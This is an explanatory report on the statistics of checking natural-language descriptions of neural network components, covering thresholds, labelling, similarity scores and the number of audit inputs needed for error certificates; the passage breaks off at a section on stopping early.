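# How many inputs it takes to check what a part of a neural network does

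## What is being checked, and what counts as a certificate

Mechanistic interpretability studies the internal workings of neural networks. A neural network turns an input, such as a passage of text, into an output, such as a guess at the next word, by computing a long series of intermediate numbers. Developers write the training procedure that sets the network's weights, the stored numbers that govern each step, but nobody decides in advance what a given step will do. Researchers therefore describe parts of the trained network in short phrases, such as "this neuron fires on text about chess" or "this attention head picks out the object of a verb".

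Such a description is a hypothesis and may be wrong. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) regret that the field has often mistaken such hypotheses for conclusions. Checking a description means running inputs through the network and comparing what the part does with what the description predicts. How many inputs that takes depends on what the part is, exactly what the description claims, where the inputs come from and how much error the user can accept.

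### Neurons, latents, heads and circuits

A component is any part of a network that someone wants to describe. The simplest is a neuron, which computes a weighted sum of numbers from the layer before it, passes the sum through a fixed nonlinear function and outputs one number, its activation. A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), and each neuron has an activation at every token. A neuron fires when its activation exceeds a stated threshold.

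Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond strongly to several concepts that look unrelated to a human. Researchers have therefore turned to other units. One is a direction in activation space, which is a weighted sum of many neurons' activations. Another is the latent of a sparse autoencoder, a small extra network trained on the activations of one layer. Its encoder turns those activations into a much longer list of numbers, called latents, nearly all of which are zero, and its decoder rebuilds the original activations from the list. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, used autoencoders with up to 262,000 latents per layer, of which fewer than 60 were non-zero at a time. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Mechanistic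 Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* that the same activity can be decomposed in other ways, so a description of a latent is tied to one particular autoencoder.

An attention head moves information between tokens. At each position, it assigns a weight to each of the other positions it can access, then adds the weighted mixture of their contents to the running sum that later layers use. *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026) reviews the best-known cases. In the language model BERT, some heads link verbs to their direct objects and others link nouns to their determiners, with over 75% accuracy. Induction heads continue repeated patterns. If B followed A earlier in the text, they lead the model to predict B when A appears again. This behaviour takes two heads, which form a small circuit, meaning a subset of the network's components and connections that jointly carry out some behaviour.

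A neuron, a direction and a latent each yield one number per input, so "does it fire on x?" has a yes-or-no answer. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) builds its whole framework on such components and leaves out attention heads. A head produces a pattern of weights and a list of numbers, so someone must first choose a yes-or-no question about them, such as "does most of the weight fall on the direct object?" For a circuit, the natural question is how disturbing the circuit changes the output.

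### Where descriptions come from

The usual method is to run a large body of text or images through the network, record the component's activation on each input, and have a person or a language model name what the inputs with the highest activations have in common. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 do the naming for all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL, an older and smaller model. According to Bau Lab's *Automated Interpretability*, the search covered 50,000 text examples, and GPT-4 saw the top 20 for each neuron.

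Paulo and colleagues recorded latents over 10 million tokens and showed the describing model 40 passages of 32 tokens for each latent, at a cost of about $200 per million descriptions. Showing the model the top-activating passages led to concise, specific descriptions that didn't cover the weaker activations, while showing it passages from the whole range of activation sometimes led to descriptions too broad to be useful.

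A test usually follows, and it can be very small. In *Sparse Transformer* (2026), GPT-4o-mini described each of 100 neurons and then used the description to classify 20 held-out passages, ten on which the neuron fired and ten on which it did not. The average accuracy over all 2,000 judgements was 0.866, which is decent evidence about the model's neurons as a group, but each neuron was tested on only 20 passages. The even split is also far from ordinary text, where most components are inactive nearly all the time. Paulo and colleagues put the share of passages that activate a given autoencoder latent below 0.01%.

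Plausible descriptions are also easy to find. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) had two annotators look for a common pattern in sets of ten sentences. Both annotators found one in 80% of the sets that most activated a neuron, 82% of the sets that most activated a random direction in activation space, and 14% of the sets drawn at random. Looking at the inputs that most activate a component will therefore suggest a description for almost any component, even one we have no reason to think is meaningful.

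### The check

Suppose a neuron has the description "fires on text about chess". Let f(x) = 1 when the neuron fires on input x, and f(x) = 0 otherwise. The description must also become a function, so let c(x) = 1 when x has the concept, which here means x is about chess, and c(x) = 0 otherwise. *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (Yan, Oikarinen and Weng, 2025) uses this setup but also allows c(x) to be a probability.

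Turning a verbal description into a function c(x) requires deciding which inputs the description covers. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) discusses the description "years between 2000 and 2003", which may or may not include 2000 and 2003. A description such as "text about chess" is also ambiguous, because it may or may not cover a news item about a chess champion's divorce. Until someone settles such cases, c(x) is undefined and its errors can't be counted.

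Next comes the probing distribution D, a stated rule for drawing inputs, for example "a random passage of 256 tokens from this web corpus". The error of the description is then

error = P(f(x) ≠ c(x)), with x drawn from D.

Other similarity scores can replace this error rate, but some need far more data. The inputs must also be independent draws. Neighbouring tokens in a passage are not independent, so 10 million tokens in passages of 256 amount to at most about 39,000 independent draws.

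The error tolerance ε is the largest error the user will accept, and a certificate is a statement that the error is at most ε. When the true error exceeds ε, an unlucky draw of inputs can still lead the procedure to issue a certificate, but the probability of this must be at most δ, the failure probability. For example, with ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, a description that is wrong on more than 5% of inputs is certified at most 1% of the time.

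δ limits the chance, over the random draw of inputs, that a bad description passes, which is different from the chance that a certified description is bad. Suppose a laboratory submits 1,000 descriptions, 990 of them bad, at δ = 0.01. About ten of the bad ones may pass, along with at most ten good ones, so half of the certificates may be wrong. Such a high share of bad descriptions is plausible, since OpenAI reported that the vast majority of neuron descriptions written by GPT-4 scored poorly.

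The guarantee also requires an audit set, which consists of new inputs drawn after the description is final. If someone came up with the description "chess" by reading twenty passages, those passages will fit it even if it is wrong, so they can't be used to test it. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng also ask researchers to separate the data used to come up with a description from the data used to test it.

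### Why the distribution belongs in the certificate

The error is an average over D, so inputs that D never produces don't affect it. A description that fails on every legal text and holds everywhere else has an error of 0.01 on a corpus that is 1% legal texts, and an error of 1 on a corpus of contracts.

Bolukbasi and colleagues found that the sentences that most activated neuron 221 in BERT's final layer followed different patterns in different datasets, even though the network was the same. In questions from Quora, they asked about the meaning of songs. In Wikipedia, they described historical events and opened with a date. In a sample of novels, they showed characters taking things out of briefcases and pockets. Across four datasets, the neurons in the study averaged 2.5 distinct patterns each.

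Even passage length can matter. Paulo and colleagues found that 15% of the latents in one large autoencoder never fired in 10 million tokens of web text split into 256-token passages. The figure was 5% with 1,024-token passages, and 1% on a corpus closer to the original training data. If a latent never fires in a sample, the description "never fires" would pass any check on that sample. A certificate is therefore incomplete without a stated input distribution, and one that holds for web text is not guaranteed to hold for a deployed chatbot's conversations.

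### Firing, causing and always

So far the claim has been the observational one that the component fires on inputs with the concept and not on others, up to an error of ε. People often want more than this from a description.

A causal claim is about how the component affects the output. Testing it requires an intervention, which means replacing the component's activation with another value and measuring the change in the output. OpenAI gives the example of a neuron that fires on full stops. The neuron might cause the next word to start with a capital letter, or it might add one to a count of sentences, and it is impossible to tell which from its firing pattern alone.

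Huang and colleagues tested both sorts of claim on 300 of the neurons that GPT-4 had supposedly explained best. On average, a neuron fired on 64% of the test sentences that contained its concept, and only half of the sentences it fired on contained it. To test the causal claim, they took prompts such as "The year after 2023 is", replaced the neuron's value with its value from a prompt about another year, and checked whether the answer changed accordingly. They found no evidence that the neurons played the causal role their descriptions suggested. Conversely, Paulo and colleagues describe a latent that makes the model produce words to do with reputation but has no simple pattern in its inputs.

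An effect on the output does not fully establish a component's role. Hu and colleagues note that when researchers disable an attention head, later parts of the network may partly compensate, so the measured change reflects the network's response as well as the head's own contribution.

The strongest claim is that the component behaves as described on every possible input. Everyday descriptions tend to take this form ("fires on all and only text about chess"), and a single counterexample refutes them. Random sampling can find a counterexample, but it cannot establish the claim when there are far more possible inputs than samples. A certificate with ε above zero allows exceptions, and these may be exactly the inputs that matter for safety.

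### What each kind of evidence costs

Observing activations takes little computation because one forward pass, a single run of the network on an input, gives the activation of every neuron. The same passes can therefore be used for all components.

For concept labels, someone has to decide c(x) separately for each description. In *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) estimated that labelling a full image dataset for one neuron and one description, with three paid raters per image, would cost about $600. The raters were wrong about 13% of the time, even on clear concepts such as "lizard". If ten images in a thousand show a lizard, a single rater with that error rate will mark about nine of them, along with about 129 images without one.

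A language model can do the labelling for much less money. In one of Paulo and colleagues' cheaper set-ups, it cost about half a cent to judge 100 passages for one latent. But the certificate is then about agreement with the labelling model, whose mistakes become part of c(x).

Interventions also require forward passes, but each component needs its own. Observing 131,000 latents on 10,000 inputs takes 10,000 passes, while intervening on each latent separately on each input takes 1.3 billion. Sharkey and colleagues describe faster methods that use gradients to approximate the effects.

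### Sampling, choosing and reading

How the checker can access the component matters as much as how many inputs it can test. With random sampling, the checker draws inputs from D without choosing them, and the error rate in the sample estimates the error rate over D.

A checker who may choose the inputs can look for cases where the description fails. Huang and colleagues imagine a neuron that fires only on "2000" but is described as firing on "year 2000 and 2001". The scoring method of Bills and colleagues used five top-activating examples and five random ones, and five random passages will rarely contain "2001". A checker who writes a sentence containing "2001" finds the mistake at once. Chosen inputs do not directly give an error rate, because the checker picked them to expose errors. If the description fails on half of them, that does not mean it would fail on half of D.

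One can also check a component by reading its weights, without running the network. The weights determine the component's behaviour on every input, so in principle an argument from them can support a universal claim. In practice this is difficult for a neuron deep in the network, because it depends on everything before it. Sharkey and colleagues observe that the field has paid little attention to how weights produce the activations it studies.

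### What moves the number

Once the claim, the distribution, ε and δ are fixed, the number of inputs needed still depends on three quantities. One is the number of candidate descriptions, |C|. If someone compares a neuron with 1,000 concepts and reports the best match, there are 1,000 chances for a concept to appear to fit well by luck.

The number of inputs needed also depends on how rare the concept is. If one input in a thousand is about chess, then 1,000 random inputs contain on average only one that can test whether the neuron fires on chess.

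The last is the size of the network. A larger network has more components to describe, so more errors can accumulate. Checking all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL separately at δ = 0.01 could let through some 3,000 bad descriptions. Size may also make a single check harder when the claim is about how the whole network is put together and each input reveals only a little of that.

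## Turning a description into a measurable claim

A checker needs to know which number they are estimating before they can work out how many inputs to draw. The description "fires on text about chess" doesn't specify one. Someone has to decide which activation level counts as firing, who or what judges whether a text is about chess, and which similarity score to use when comparing the firing with those judgments. The same description of the same neuron can look excellent or useless depending on these decisions.

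### The firing threshold

Researchers set the threshold in different ways. Huang and colleagues counted any activation above zero as firing. In their simulations, Yan and colleagues counted the top 5% of activations. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng usually choose the percentage that works best for each similarity score on a small held-out set of neurons. Zero is a natural threshold for a sparse autoencoder latent because nearly all its activations are exactly zero, but many neurons have no such obvious cut-off.

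The threshold limits the scores a description can reach. Suppose a neuron fires on 5% of passages and only 0.1% of passages are about chess. Then at most one firing in fifty can be on chess, even if every chess passage activates the neuron more than every other passage does. In that case, raising the threshold so that the neuron fires only on the top 0.1% of passages would make it match the description perfectly.

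A high threshold, by contrast, hides the weaker activations, which may have a different meaning. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) reports experiments in which blocking only the range of activations associated with a concept suppressed that concept and damaged other concepts less than blocking the whole neuron did. A neuron whose meaning varies with its activation may need several descriptions, each for a stated range.

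A passage also has many tokens, so the checker needs a rule for combining their activations. Huang and colleagues took the highest activation when a phrase spanned several tokens. If the same rule is applied to whole passages, a latent is more likely to count as firing on a longer passage. For example, a latent that fires on one token in 10,000, scattered at random, will fire somewhere in about 2.5% of 256-token passages.

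The checker should fix the threshold and the combining rule before drawing the audit set. Otherwise they could try several thresholds and report the one with the best score. It is also better to record the threshold as an activation value than as a percentage, because the cutoff for the top 5% can vary between samples.

### Who decides whether the concept is present

Concept labels can come from an existing labelled dataset, human raters, a model, or inputs generated to contain the concept. Existing datasets cover only concepts already labelled. Raters and models can label inputs for almost any concept but make mistakes. When several raters disagree, a common rule is to set c(x) = 1 if at least half of them say x contains the concept.

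For convenience, a checker might ask a language model for 20 sentences about chess, label those as chess, and label everything in an ordinary corpus as not chess. But some of the corpus will be about chess and will have the wrong label. The generated sentences are all about chess, so they can show how often the neuron fires on chess but not what else it fires on.

Huang and colleagues used two sets of sentences. For the first, they had GPT-3.5 generate sentences containing the concept. For the second, they searched a large corpus for text on which the neuron fired and asked GPT-3.5 whether that text contained the concept. When they checked the sentences by hand, over 95% were valid.

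### A running example

Once f(x) and c(x) are each 0 or 1, every input falls into one of four cells. Yan and colleagues use the following probabilities to simulate a rare concept. The probabilities do not come from a real neuron, and the chess label is invented.

| | Not about chess (c = 0) | About chess (c = 1) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent (f = 0) | 0.9499 | 0.0001 | 0.95 |
| Fires (f = 1) | 0.0491 | 0.0009 | 0.05 |
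| Total | 0.999 | 0.001 | 1 |

In 10,000 passages, roughly ten are about chess. The neuron fires on nine of those and on 491 passages about other things. The usual similarity scores all come from these four numbers.

| Score | What it measures | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Share of all inputs on which f(x) = c(x) | 0.9499 + 0.0009 = 0.951 |
| Recall | Share of inputs with the concept on which the neuron fires | 0.0009 / 0.001 = 0.90 |
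| Precision | Share of inputs on which the neuron fires that have the concept | 0.0009 / 0.05 = 0.018 |
| Intersection over union (IoU) | Inputs that fire and have the concept, divided by inputs that do at least one of the two | 0.0009 / 0.0501 = 0.018 |
| F1 | 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) | 0.035 |
| AUROC | Probability that a random input with the concept has a higher activation than a random input without it, counting ties as half | 0.925 |
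| Correlation | How closely f and c vary together, from −1 to 1 | 0.123 |

AUROC stands for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". It normally uses the full range of activations. The value in the table uses only whether the neuron fired, in which case AUROC is the average of the recall (0.90) and the share of non-chess passages on which the neuron is silent (0.951). The correlation is

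[P(f=1, c=1) − P(f=1)·P(c=1)] / √[P(f=1)·P(f=0)·P(c=1)·P(c=0)].

The neuron fires on 90% of chess passages (a recall of 0.90), but only 1.8% of the passages on which it fires are about chess (a precision of 0.018). A passage on which it fires is still 18 times as likely to be about chess as a random passage, so the neuron carries some information about chess.

The accuracy of 0.951 is misleading because the neuron is silent on 95% of passages, so the description "never fires" already has an accuracy of 0.95. Mentioning chess improves the accuracy by less than 0.001. The chess description has an error of 0.0492 and "never fires" has an error of 0.05, so both would qualify for a certificate with an error tolerance of ε = 0.05.

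All of these values also depend on the input distribution. If half the passages in the test set were about chess, the same neuron's precision would be about 0.95 instead of 0.018.

Papers differ in how they use "precision" and "recall". Yan and colleagues use them as in the table, treating the neuron as a detector of the concept. Huang and colleagues treat the description as a predictor of the neuron, which swaps the two terms. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng also swap them, although the same three researchers wrote the Yan paper. Their results appear below in the table's terms.

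### Two sanity checks for scores

Oikarinen, Yan and Weng fitted 19 earlier evaluation methods into a single framework. Each method computes a score from two lists, the component's activations and the concept labels, with one entry per input in each list. They then compared 18 scores by making a correct description worse in a known way and checking whether the score fell.

The missing labels test removes each positive label with probability one half. This imitates a description that is too narrow, such as "black cats" for a neuron that fires on all cats. The extra labels test roughly doubles the number of positive labels by adding them to random inputs. This imitates a description that is too broad, such as "animals" for a neuron that fires only on dogs. A fall in a score counts if it exceeds 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1, and a score passes if it falls for more than 90% of neurons in each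 test. The table gives the share of neurons for which each score fell, averaged over several vision and language models.

| Score | Missing labels | Extra labels | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 98.7% | 0.0% | Fails |
| Recall | 45.7% | 99.8% | Fails |
| Accuracy | 23.8% | 70.4% | Fails |
| AUROC | 52.8% | 100.0% | Fails |
| IoU | 93.6% | 99.8% | Passes |
| F1 | 93.7% | 99.8% | Passes |
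| Correlation | 99.4% | 99.9% | Passes |

Precision and recall each fail one test. Recall stays the same on average if half the chess passages lose their label at random, because the neuron still fires on about 90% of those that keep it. Extra labels can't lower precision, because they can't reduce the number of firings that count as chess.

Accuracy fails both tests because most concepts are rare. Take a neuron that matches its concept perfectly, and let γ be the share of inputs with the concept. Removing half the positive labels lowers accuracy by γ/2, and doubling their number lowers it by γ. For a concept as rare as chess in the example, accuracy drops by only 0.0005 and 0.001. IoU drops from 1 to 0.5 in both tests, however rare the concept is.

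Cosine similarity and the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) also passed. AUPRC summarises precision across a range of thresholds. Cosine similarity is like correlation except that it doesn't subtract the averages first, which makes it fragile. When Oikarinen, Yan and Weng added 1 to every activation in one network, cosine similarity became almost useless for picking out correct descriptions, while the other scores did not change.

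Passing these tests is a minimum requirement, but they start from a description that is already right. IoU would fail the extra labels test on the chess example, where the match is weak. Doubling the number of chess labels by adding random ones raises IoU slightly, from 0.0180 to 0.0186, because the neuron fires on about 5% of random passages and the existing overlap is only 1.8%. The correlation falls from 0.123 to 0.087, as it should. IoU is therefore reasonable for comparing good descriptions, but it can rise when a poor description is made vaguer.

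Another experiment also supports using correlation. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng took neurons whose function they knew, mostly output neurons trained to recognise a particular class, and measured how reliably each score ranked correct descriptions above incorrect ones. Correlation averaged 0.88, IoU 0.81, accuracy 0.72 and precision 0.67, on a scale where 1 is perfect and random guessing is near 0. The researchers acknowledge that neurons deeper inside a network may behave differently.

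### Why the top activations are not enough

In the most common human evaluation, raters see the inputs that most activate a neuron and judge whether the description fits them. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng point out that this measures only one side of the claim, the share of firing inputs that have the concept, which they call recall and this report calls precision. The method is popular partly because nobody has to label the inputs on which the neuron doesn't fire.

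In one example, a neuron that fires on pets is tested on pictures of two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The description "animal" fits all three pictures on which the neuron fires, so its precision is 1. But the neuron fires on only three of the six animals, so its recall is 0.5, which raters can't discover if they see only the pictures that activate the neuron most. The description "dog" has a recall of 1 because the neuron fires on both dogs, but a precision of 0.67 because the neuron also fires on the cat.

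Top activations don't even show a description's precision at an ordinary threshold. In ten million passages, the neuron in the running example would fire on about 500,000, of which 9,000 would be about chess. The 20 strongest activations could all be on chess passages, and raters who saw them would all approve the description, although more than 98% of the passages the neuron fires on are about something else.

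Descriptions are often too broad. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that about half the latents in one test received near-perfect descriptions, while the rest received descriptions that were too broad to varying degrees. Its example is a latent that fires on "Tom" only after "Hello". If "Tom" never appears without "Hello" in the dataset, the description "fires on Tom" gets a perfect score. No similarity score can reveal the error in that case, so the checker needs inputs that contain "Tom" without "Hello".

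Oikarinen and colleagues therefore had raters help estimate the correlation over all inputs. They describe their study as the first crowd-sourced one to do so.

### Graded claims and simulation

Some descriptions cover how strongly a component fires as well as when, such as "the more a passage is about chess, the higher the activation." Checking a graded claim like this requires the component's actual activation on each input and a number from the description to compare it with, such as a predicted activation. The usual score is again the correlation, now between the predicted and actual activations.

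A high correlation does not mean that the predicted values are right, because multiplying every prediction by ten leaves the correlation unchanged. For a claim about the size of the activation, the average prediction error is a better measure. Spearman correlation failed both sanity checks, although it compares only the rank order of the inputs and so seems to suit a claim like "more chess, more activation". It failed because most inputs neither activate the component nor have the concept, and their order dominates the result.

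For sparse autoencoder latents, Paulo and colleagues argue that an on/off claim is usually enough. Because a latent is nearly always zero, guessing zero when it should be inactive and its average non-zero value when it should be active predicts most of its variation. This argument is weaker for neurons that are active much of the time.

Language models now score most graded claims. In simulation scoring, which OpenAI introduced in 2023, a model reads the description and predicts the activation at each token. The score is the correlation between the predicted and true activations. OpenAI found over 1,000 neurons in GPT-2 XL whose descriptions scored at least 0.8. It took this to mean that the descriptions accounted for most of the neurons' "top-activating behavior", which is only part of their behaviour.

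The 300 descriptions that Huang and colleagues tested came from this high-scoring group, yet their average F1 was only 0.56. Within the group, simulation scores barely correlated with F1 (−0.1). The narrow range of simulation scores may partly explain the weak correlation, but a simulation score of 0.8 still doesn't guarantee a good description.

The main reason is that half of the passages OpenAI chose were top-activating, which pushes the score towards measuring precision alone. The few random passages rarely expose a description that is too broad. In the tests by Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, correlation passed both sanity checks with random inputs but failed when half the inputs were top-activating.

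Cheaper methods use the model for yes-or-no predictions. In detection, it predicts whether a passage activates the component. In fuzzing, it predicts whether the marked tokens in a passage are the ones that activate the component. Paulo and colleagues estimated that using a Llama model to score 100,000 latents on 100 passages each would cost $588 by detection and about $3,600 by the cheaper form of simulation.

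Fuzzing and detection catch different mistakes. The research group EleutherAI gives the example of a latent that fires on "stop" only after "don't" or "won't". The description "the word stop" may do well on fuzzing because it identifies the right token, but detection can show that it is too broad by including passages where "stop" appears in other contexts.

Detection tests often use equal numbers of activating and non-activating passages, which can greatly inflate recall. For example, a latent might fire on one passage in 10,000, and its description might fit all of those passages and 1% of the others. Over the full distribution, the latent fires on about 1% of the passages that fit the description, but in a half-and-half test it appears to fire on 99% of them.

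These scores also vary with details unrelated to the component. Van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) compared four methods in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*. They found that detection was the most stable, while fuzzing scores changed substantially when only the wording of the description changed. They ask researchers to report the corpus, the method for selecting activating examples, the number of random draws and the model that wrote the descriptions.

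### Choosing the score from the use

The score should measure the mistake that would matter to whoever relies on the description.

Someone who uses the neuron as an alarm for chess needs high recall, to avoid missing cases, and enough precision to keep the number of false alarms manageable. The neuron in the example would catch 90% of chess passages but raise about 55 false alarms for each correct one, which is acceptable only if checking an alarm takes very little effort.

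Precision is the measure to use for working out what it means when the neuron fires on a particular input. Someone who concluded that the passage was about chess whenever the example neuron fired would be wrong 98% of the time.

A claim that the neuron fires on all and only chess text needs a minimum for both precision and recall. IoU or F1 can combine them into one number, but you can see from the two values whether the description is too broad or too narrow. Correlation over randomly drawn inputs is the best-supported choice for predicting how strongly the neuron will activate or for ranking many candidate descriptions. Accuracy is suitable only when all mistakes are equally serious and it is reported alongside the accuracy of always predicting that the neuron doesn't fire. None of these scores is enough for someone who wants to change the model's output by altering the neuron, because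 they don't measure effects.

A complete claim about the chess neuron might read: "For 256-token passages drawn at random from this web corpus, with concept labels from this model, the neuron's highest activation exceeds 2.1 on at least 80% of passages about chess, and at least 50% of the passages on which it exceeds 2.1 are about chess." If 2.1 is the cutoff for the neuron's top 5%, the first half is true and the second is false.

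## How many inputs one fixed description needs

Suppose the chess description is final and the checker has set the firing threshold before collecting the audit set. On each input, the description either matches the neuron or makes a mistake. If the n inputs are independent draws from D, each is like a toss of the same biased coin, which comes up "mistake" with probability p, the true error. The checker has to learn about p from these n tosses.

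In *Tutorial on Practical Prediction Theory for Classification*, Langford (2005) sets out the mathematics for classifiers, which are rules that sort inputs into two classes. A description predicts "fires" or "doesn't fire" for each input, so it is a classifier and the same results apply.

### When the description makes no mistakes

The cheapest certificate comes from a run without mistakes. If the true error is at least ε, the description is right on a single input with probability at most 1 − ε, and right on all n inputs with probability at most (1 − ε)^n. A checker who issues a certificate only after n correct predictions will therefore certify a bad description with at most that probability. To keep it below δ, they need

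n ≥ ln(1/δ) / (−ln(1 − ε)), which is slightly less than ln(1/δ)/ε.

At 95% confidence (δ = 0.05), this comes to 299 inputs for an error tolerance of 1% and 2,995 for 0.1%. Mandap, Hipolito and colleagues (2026), in *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening*, derive the same 2,995 as the number of human documents needed to show that an AI-text detector wrongly flags fewer than one in a thousand. Doctors use a shortcut based on the same calculation. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, remind surgeons that if none of n patients had a complication, the risk could still be as high as 3/n, where 3 is ln(20) rounded.

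Higher confidence requires relatively few extra inputs because δ appears only inside a logarithm. With a 1% tolerance, going from 95% to 99.9% confidence raises the number of inputs needed from 299 to 688. The *Sparse Transformer* study tested each neuron on only 20 passages. At 95% confidence, a perfect score on 20 passages rules out only error rates above 14% for the mix of passages used in the test.

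Good descriptions often fail this test. A description with a true error of 0.5% is well within a 1% tolerance, but it gets through 299 inputs without a mistake only 22% of the time. Labelling mistakes also count against the description, so a perfect description checked by a labeller who is wrong on 0.5% of inputs has the same 22% chance of passing.

By drawing more inputs, a checker can allow for a few mistakes at the same tolerance and confidence: at most one mistake in 473 inputs, or two in 628. A description with a true error of 0.1% passes the 299-input test 74% of the time and the 473-input test 92% of the time. The checker has to choose the test before seeing any results.

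### Estimating the error rate

Often the checker wants to know what the error rate is, and not only whether it is below some limit. The standard tool is Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far the average of independent observations is likely to fall from its true value. Let p̂ be the share of mistakes in the audit set. In this subsection, ε is the margin of the estimate. The inequality is

P(|p̂ − p| ≥ ε) ≤ 2·exp(−2nε²).

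Seldin (2025) gives a full proof in *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty*. The proof uses the quantity exp(λn(p̂ − p)), where λ is a positive number. This quantity is large when the sample contains too many mistakes. A non-negative quantity with average A exceeds a level B with probability at most A/B. Because the inputs are independent, the average of the exponential is a product of n separate averages, each at most exp(λ²/8). The probability that p̂ is too high by more than ε is therefore at most exp(nλ²/8 − λnε). This bound is smallest when λ = 4ε, where it equals exp(−2nε²). The same argument gives the same bound for estimates that are too low, and adding the two bounds gives the factor of 2.

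Setting the right-hand side equal to δ and solving for n gives

n = ln(2/δ)/(2ε²).

At 95% confidence, this formula gives 738 inputs for a margin of ±5 percentage points and 18,445 for ±1 point. Yan and colleagues apply it to the accuracy of neuron descriptions.

| Tolerance or margin ε | No mistakes, error below ε | Hoeffding, error known to ±ε |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 738 |
| 1% | 299 | 18,445 |
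| 0.1% | 2,995 | 1,844,440 |

The proof assumes that the inputs are independent. Seldin points out that without independence, the observed average may never approach the true one, however large the sample. Pages from one website can be dependent, and so can neighbouring tokens in a passage. Langford calls independence the only assumption in this theory that nobody can verify.

### Why one cost grows faster than the other

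Making ε ten times smaller multiplies the first number of inputs by about ten and the second by a hundred, because p̂ varies randomly with standard deviation √(p(1 − p)/n).

When p is near one half, the standard deviation is about 0.5/√n, and bringing it down to ε takes about 1/(4ε²) inputs. When p is about as small as ε, the standard deviation is about √(ε/n), and about 1/ε inputs are enough. A description that is nearly always right produces nearly the same result in every sample, so estimating p takes fewer inputs. Hoeffding's inequality doesn't account for this, because its guarantee has to hold for every p.

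### Exact intervals and variance-aware bounds

A checker can benefit from a low error rate without knowing in advance that it is low. The Clopper–Pearson interval directly uses the binomial distribution, which gives the probability of each possible number of mistakes. After k mistakes in n inputs, its upper limit is the largest error rate p at which the probability of k or fewer mistakes is at least δ. When k = 0, this limit is the zero-failure bound.

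Variance-aware bounds are formulas that approximate this calculation. One that Langford gives has the upper limit

p̂ + √(2·p̂·ln(1/δ)/n) + 2·ln(1/δ)/n.

If there are no mistakes, only the last term remains, and it shrinks as 1/n. With many mistakes, the middle term dominates and shrinks as 1/√n. The table shows the upper limit on the true error at 95% confidence after 1,000 inputs.

| Mistakes in 1,000 inputs | Hoeffding | Variance-aware | Exact |
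|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.9% | 0.6% | 0.3% |
| 10 | 4.9% | 2.4% | 1.7% |
| 400 | 43.9% | 45.5% | 42.6% |

The exact limit is the lowest in every row, and a computer can calculate it instantly, so there is little reason to report the others. Hoeffding's formula is useful for planning, but it can greatly overstate how many inputs are needed. If the observed error rate is 2%, an exact interval reaches ±1 percentage point after roughly 1,100 inputs, compared with 18,445 under Hoeffding's formula. Even in the worst case, an error rate of one half, the exact interval takes about 9,700.

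Many researchers instead use the normal approximation, which adds and subtracts about two standard deviations. It fails badly for good descriptions. As Langford notes, the interval has zero width when there are no mistakes, even if few inputs were tested. In simulations with fewer than 50 samples in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026), nominal 95% intervals of this type often contained the true value only about 92.5% of the time, even for proportions between 0.5 and 0.7. Clopper–Pearson intervals always contained it at least 95% of the time. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) also warns against the normal approximation in small tests, though it notes that Clopper–Pearson intervals are often wider than necessary.

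No interval helps much when the true error is very close to the tolerance. The chess description in the running example has an error of 4.92%, and a checker would need about 200,000 inputs to have just a 50% chance of certifying that the error is below 5%.

### Why a better analysis can't avoid these costs

A description with error ε makes no mistakes on n inputs with probability (1 − ε)^n, and when that happens it looks the same as a perfect description. Any procedure that always certifies a perfect description must therefore certify the flawed one at least that often. For a 1% tolerance at 95% confidence, this makes the minimum exactly 299 inputs. A procedure that rejected half of all perfect descriptions would still need 230.

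Anyone who can estimate error rates to slightly better than ±5 points can tell a description with a 45% error rate from one with a 55% error rate, so estimating that precisely takes at least as many inputs as telling the two apart. Because the inputs are independent, only the number of mistakes matters, not their order. In 100 inputs we expect 45 mistakes from one description and 55 from the other, but each count typically varies by about 5, so even the best possible guess about which description produced the mistakes is wrong about 16% of the time. Getting this down to 5% takes about 270 inputs, or about 6,800 if the error rates are 49% and 51%.

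*Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019) proves a general version using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how different two probability distributions are. For error rates of ½ − ε and ½ + ε, one input contributes a divergence of about 8ε², and n independent inputs contribute n times as much. Pinsker's inequality then implies that the probability of any given verdict can differ between the two cases by at most 2ε√n. A procedure that is right with probability 1 − δ in both cases needs a difference of at least 1 − 2δ, so

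n ≥ (1 − 2δ)²/(4ε²).

This gives a weaker minimum than the direct calculation (81 inputs for ±5 points), but it covers every possible way of analysing the sample.

Canetti, Even and Goldreich proved in *Lower Bounds for Sampling Algorithms for Estimating the Average* (1994) that the number of inputs must also grow with ln(1/δ). Hoeffding's formula is therefore within a constant factor of the best possible in the worst case. Their result also applies to a checker who chooses each input after seeing the previous answers. Choosing inputs can help only if the checker knows something about where the mistakes are likely to be.

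### Stopping early

All the numbers so far are for a checker who chose n in advance. Because labels cost money, a checker may want to look at the results along the way and stop when they look good.

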